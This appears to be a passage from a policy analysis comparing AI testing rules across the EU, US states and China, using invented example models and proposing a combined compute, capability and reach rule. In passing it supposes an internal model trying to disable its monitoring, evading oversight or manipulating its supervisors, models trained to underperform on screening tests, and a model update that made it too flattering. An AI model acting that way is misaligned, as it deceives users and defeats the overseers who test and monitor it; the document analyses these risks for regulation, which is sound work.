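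AI regulators could copy the floor on modelled risk fairly directly. Suppose a model would need 1,000 hours of expert evaluation based on a standard outside test, but only 300 based on the developer's own results. With a floor of 72.5 per cent, the developer would have to pay for 725 hours. An honest developer would still save something by doing good evaluations, and the floor would limit a dishonest developer's savings to 275 hours.

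Deployment reach corresponds to the surcharge, because it affects how much harm a failure does to other people. The bank surcharge is added to the requirement for the bank's own risk, and it depends on more than size. A model used by 10 million people who could switch to another chatbot within a minute is less of a concern than one that runs appointments and prescriptions for a thousand hospitals with no backup. Counting users would wrongly rank the chatbot as the greater concern. The size tiers in American AI bills are based on a company's finances, which are an even worse measure of who depends on its models.

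The most important difference between bank capital and AI testing is that capital absorbs losses, whereas testing only finds problems. A bank with $4 billion of capital can survive $1 billion more in losses than a bank with $3 billion, whether the losses come from bad mortgages, fraud or something nobody thought of. This is why a leverage ratio can be useful despite being crude. A thousand extra hours spent testing whether a model can hack will not show whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, just as extra stress tests with falling interest rates would not have shown SVB's exposure to rising ones.

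A compute threshold is therefore a weaker backstop than a leverage ratio if it triggers only more testing. It can ensure that someone examines a large model whose developer reports low scores, but the result still depends on whether the examiners look for the right thing. The nearest equivalents to capital are precautions that limit harm from many causes, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft, releasing it gradually and being able to withdraw it quickly. A regulator could require some of these for every model above a compute threshold, whatever the tests found. These precautions still would not cover everything that capital covers in a bank. Withdrawal doesn't work for open-weight models, and money set aside in advance can compensate the victims of an attack but can't undo it.

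## Four example models under each rule

The imaginary bank in the previous section needed different amounts of capital under different rules. AI testing rules differ even more, because a model that gets months of testing under one rule may get none under another. This table compares the results of applying every rule to the same four models. The models are invented, and every figure is an assumption.

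| | In-house model | Companion | Distilled model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10^26 | 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Users | Developer's staff | 50 million | Unknown | 1 billion |
| Users in the EU | None | 10 million | Unknown | 150 million |
| Dangerous abilities | At the frontier in hacking, biology and AI research | Weak | Near the frontier in hacking | A year behind the frontier |
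| Developer's revenue over three years | $6 billion | $300 million | $5 million | $60 billion |
| Developer's AI spending over three years | $15 billion | $80 million | $20 million | $50 billion |

The companion is a chatbot that people treat as a friend or partner. The distilled model was trained on the outputs of another company's frontier model, and its developer has published its parameters for anyone to download. The assistant's developer put most of its effort into languages, images and speech, so the model lags in hacking and biology.

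We also assume that the companion and the assistant operate in the United States, the EU and China, that the assistant can search the web as ChatGPT does, and that a teacher model's compute doesn't count towards its student's. In the next table, we treat bills and proposals as if they were in force.

| Rule | In-house model | Companion | Distilled model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably a full evaluation | Paperwork, unless designated | Less paperwork, unless designated | Full evaluation |
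| California, New York and Illinois laws | Developer's own assessment; Illinois audit from 2028 | None | None | Developer's own assessment; Illinois audit from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Licensed verifier | None | None | Licensed verifier |
| Anthropic's June framework (proposal) | Independent evaluator | None | None | Independent evaluator |
| Executive Order 14409 | No deadline without a release | None | Up to 30 days' voluntary access, unless open models are exempt | Probably none |
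| Warner's bill | None before release | Probably none | NSA access for 21 days | Perhaps NSA access, if someone could modify it to hack well |
| China's test for public services | None | 1,600 questions | Only for companies that host it | 1,600 questions |
| China's companion rules | None | Assessment of user protection | None | Only if it offers continuing emotional interaction |
| EU Digital Services Act | None | None | None | Yearly risk assessment and audit |

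Company policies would make little difference. A policy like Anthropic's, which covers the riskiest internal models, would apply to the in-house model, but the small companies behind the companion and the distilled model don't have to adopt one.

### What the rules miss

Outside China, none of these rules requires anyone to test how the companion treats its users. Its likely harms are everyday ones, such as encouraging an eating disorder or deepening someone's isolation. If each user has one conversation a day and one in a million goes badly wrong, that is 50 cases a day, or about 18,000 a year. Compute thresholds miss these harms because a small model can cause them as easily as a large one. Capability tests miss them because a model needs no special ability to flatter a lonely person.

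Training the companion with more compute wouldn't bring these harms under the American laws, because SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and the FRONTIER Act both define catastrophic risk as requiring a single large incident. The Digital Services Act covers this kind of harm, but the companion has less than a quarter of the European users the Act requires.

Compute thresholds also miss the distilled model, which used half the compute of the European threshold and a twentieth of the American one. The risk here is different, because one skilled attacker could do great damage with the model. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but amendments in March 2026 removed that clause, according to the law firm Cooley's analysis, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

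Even the original version's main duties would not have applied to this developer. They covered only companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, and 5 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $3.5 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. The clause would mainly have affected large companies distilling their own models.

California's legislators left this problem for later. In SB 53, they found that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them.

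In Europe, publishing the distilled model's parameters could reduce its developer's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office unless the model poses systemic risk. The documentation covers the model's design, training and computing resources. Without it, the Commission is less likely to notice that it should designate the model as posing systemic risk.

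### A model that never leaves the company

The in-house model's main dangers, theft and loss of control, don't depend on its having customers. California's law covers both. It requires the developer to assess the risks of internal use, including the risk that the model evades oversight, and to send the state a summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. New York requires similar summaries, as Cooley notes, and Illinois requires developers' frameworks to address internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

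The weak point is the timing, because staff could use the model for three months before any official learned what it could do. California requires a public report only when the developer makes a model available to outsiders.

The European rule is less certain to apply, because its duties generally begin when a company places a model on the market. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act exempts some purely internal uses but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also excludes systemic-risk models from the exemption. But recitals only guide how courts interpret a law.

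Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls the matter an open question and argues that the Act should apply once a developer builds a model into a working internal system, for example by giving it tools and permissions. On this reading, training the model would not trigger the Act. Using a model developed solely for scientific research would not trigger it either, but that exception is narrow and would not cover the in-house model if it helped to design the company's next product.

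### Needless tests

The assistant gets the most testing, but much of it concerns dangers that the model hardly adds to, because criminals have had access to equally capable models for a year. In the EU, its developer has to assess its ability to help with weapons and cyberattacks, using independent evaluators unless an earlier model justifies lighter treatment. The FRONTIER Act would add a verifier. A short screen could establish that the assistant is no more capable than the models already available, whereas a full evaluation of three dangers would cost about $600,000, assuming 1,000 expert hours for each danger at $200 an hour.

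The assistant's main danger is everyday failures, which the rules cover less precisely. The Digital Services Act requires a yearly assessment but no particular number of trials. China requires the same 1,600 questions for the assistant as for the companion, which has a twentieth as many users.

Some of the in-house model's testing would be unnecessary too. If the EU's Code of Practice applied, the developer would have to examine whether the model could manipulate people on a large scale, even though only staff use it. The model might still manipulate the staff who supervise it, but that risk belongs in the assessment of loss of control.

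### A combined rule

A rule could avoid most of these mistakes by using each measure for a separate decision:

- **Compute or spending decides who reports.** A developer has to report a general-purpose model if it used at least 10^24 FLOP or if the company spends over $100 million a year on AI. It then runs a short screening test for each severe danger.
- **Capability decides how deeply to test for severe harm.** A low score ends the testing for that danger, and a high score leads to a full evaluation.
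- **Expected reach decides how many trials to run for everyday failures.** This applies to every public service, including one built on another company's model.

The reporting threshold can be low because screening is cheap. The spending condition covers rich companies that train small but dangerous models.

For everyday failures, the square-root result from drug trials gives a simple formula. Starting again from 10,000 test conversations for a service with a million users:

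trials = 10,000 × √(expected users ÷ 1,000,000)

companion: 10,000 × √50 ≈ 71,000

assistant: 10,000 × √1,000 ≈ 316,000

The assistant has 20 times as many users as the companion but needs only about 4.5 times as many trials, since √20 ≈ 4.5. The formula also needs no minimum number of users, because an app with 100 users would need only 100 trials, which a hobbyist could run in an afternoon.

If no trial failed, the rule of three would put the companion's failure rate below about 1 in 24,000 and the assistant's below 1 in 105,000. At one conversation per user per day, the companion could still fail up to about 2,100 times a day and the assistant up to about 9,500. Each of the assistant's users would be better protected, but more people could be harmed in total. To set the same limit on total failures for both services, a regulator would need to require 20 times as many trials for the assistant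 as for the companion, or about 1.4 million.

For severe harm, we assume that each of three dangers (hacking, biological weapons and loss of control) takes 5 expert hours to screen for and 1,000 to evaluate fully, the same as in the earlier hacking example.

| Model | Severe-harm testing after the screen | Expert hours, including the screen | Trials for everyday failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house model | Full evaluation for all three dangers | 3,015 | None |
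| Companion | None | 15 | 71,000 |
| Distilled model | Full evaluation for hacking | 1,015 | Left to companies that host it |
| Assistant | None | 15 | 316,000 |

The total is 4,060 expert hours. A rule requiring full evaluations above 10^25 FLOP would take 6,000 hours for the in-house model and the assistant, and would still not cover the distilled model. The savings would probably be smaller in practice, because these four models differ more than most real ones do.

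The trials for everyday failures cost much less. If each simulated conversation costs 10 cents to run and grade automatically, the companion's trials would cost $7,100 and the assistant's about $32,000. A regulator could easily require several times as many trials. Deciding what they should measure is harder, as became clear when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o too flattering.

### Internal use and open weights

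The in-house model may never be released, so the full evaluation has to come before substantial internal use. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they review risks before they use a model "extensively internally", but AGORA's text does not define that phrase. A regulator could define it as giving more than 100 staff access to the model, or letting the model change the company's code without human review.

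The number of human users is also a poor guide to how often an internal model might misbehave. Suppose the in-house model carries out a million unsupervised tasks a day and tries to disable its monitoring in one of every 100,000, or ten times a day. Ruling out a rate that high with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300,000 trials without such an attempt. The number of trials for loss of control should therefore depend on how much work the model does unsupervised and how much damage one failure could do.

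For an open-weight model, all severe-harm testing has to happen before publication, and it should include versions fine-tuned to remove refusals. Experts gain little by testing safeguards that downloaders can remove. They would do more good by finding out which software the model can attack and warning the companies that maintain it.

A developer may also publish a model that it previously offered only through its own service. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, lists releasing a model's parameters as an example of a "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This provision is sensible, but it applies only to models above 10^26 FLOP. Under the combined rule, it should apply to any model that scored highly on a screen.

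### Objections to the combined rule

The rule is complicated. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that developers can apply early and easily, and that outsiders can verify. Compute and spending meet that standard fairly well, but screening scores and user forecasts do not. A startup might schedule its launch and then learn that its model needs a 1,000-hour evaluation, unless it could run the screening test itself during training.

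Developers could also manipulate each measure by stopping training at 9 × 10^23 FLOP, training the model to underperform on the screen or forecasting too few users. A bank that understates its risk still has to meet the leverage ratio. The combined rule has no such protection, because an accurate compute figure doesn't correct a false screening score.

A crude backstop would help, such as requiring at least 100 expert hours of testing per danger for every model above 10^26 FLOP, whatever its score. The assistant would again get some needless testing, costing about $60,000, but that seems a fair price for making dangerous models harder to hide. To catch small distilled models, the rule could also include New York's deleted clause without its spending conditions, although distillation would still be hard to prove.

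There may not be enough evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers wouldn't need a verifier until at least a year after the government had licensed one that could take on a client, so the duty would never begin if none were licensed. The bill would also have Congress's auditors report every year on the market for verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Illinois will need independent auditors from January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and they will probably come from the same small pool.

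The combined rule would add small developers to the queue for evaluation. Evaluating the distilled model would cost about $200,000, or 6 per cent of its estimated training cost, so money might be less of an obstacle than finding an evaluator. A regulator could put the highest-scoring models first, but it would still have to decide whether the others could launch while they waited.

People will also disagree about how much weight to give different harms. A bad answer from the companion may do more damage than one from the assistant, because users confide in the companion. These disputes matter less because the number of trials grows only with the square root of the harm. If each of the companion's failures were four times as harmful as the assistant's, the companion would need only twice as many trials, or about 141,000. It would need as many as the assistant only if its failures were 20 times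 as harmful.

A rule that merged compute, capability and reach into one score would make disputes worse. The distilled model's modest compute and few known users could offset its hacking ability. Keeping the three decisions separate avoids this.

### Capability alone

The strongest single-measure alternative to the combined rule is to screen every new model for capability, whether released or used internally, and fully evaluate those with high scores. This would give the in-house model, the distilled model and the assistant the same severe-harm testing as the combined rule. Screening would cost about $3,000 per model, so the expense to small developers is a weak reason to add a compute threshold. Better reasons are that compute is known early enough to require protection against theft during training, and that a compute threshold can catch models whose developers manipulate their capability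 scores.

However, a capability screen would not protect the companion's users, or protect the assistant's users from its ordinary mistakes. Adding tests of everyday behaviour would fix that, but a regulator would then need to decide how many trials to require, and that number would depend on the model's reach.

Legislators could instead pass two laws, one that uses capability to regulate severe dangers and another that uses reach to regulate public services. Each would be simpler than the combined rule, and they could amend one without reopening the other. The assistant's developer would have to deal with two sets of requirements, as it already does in the EU, but the companion's developer would mostly need to understand only the law on public services.
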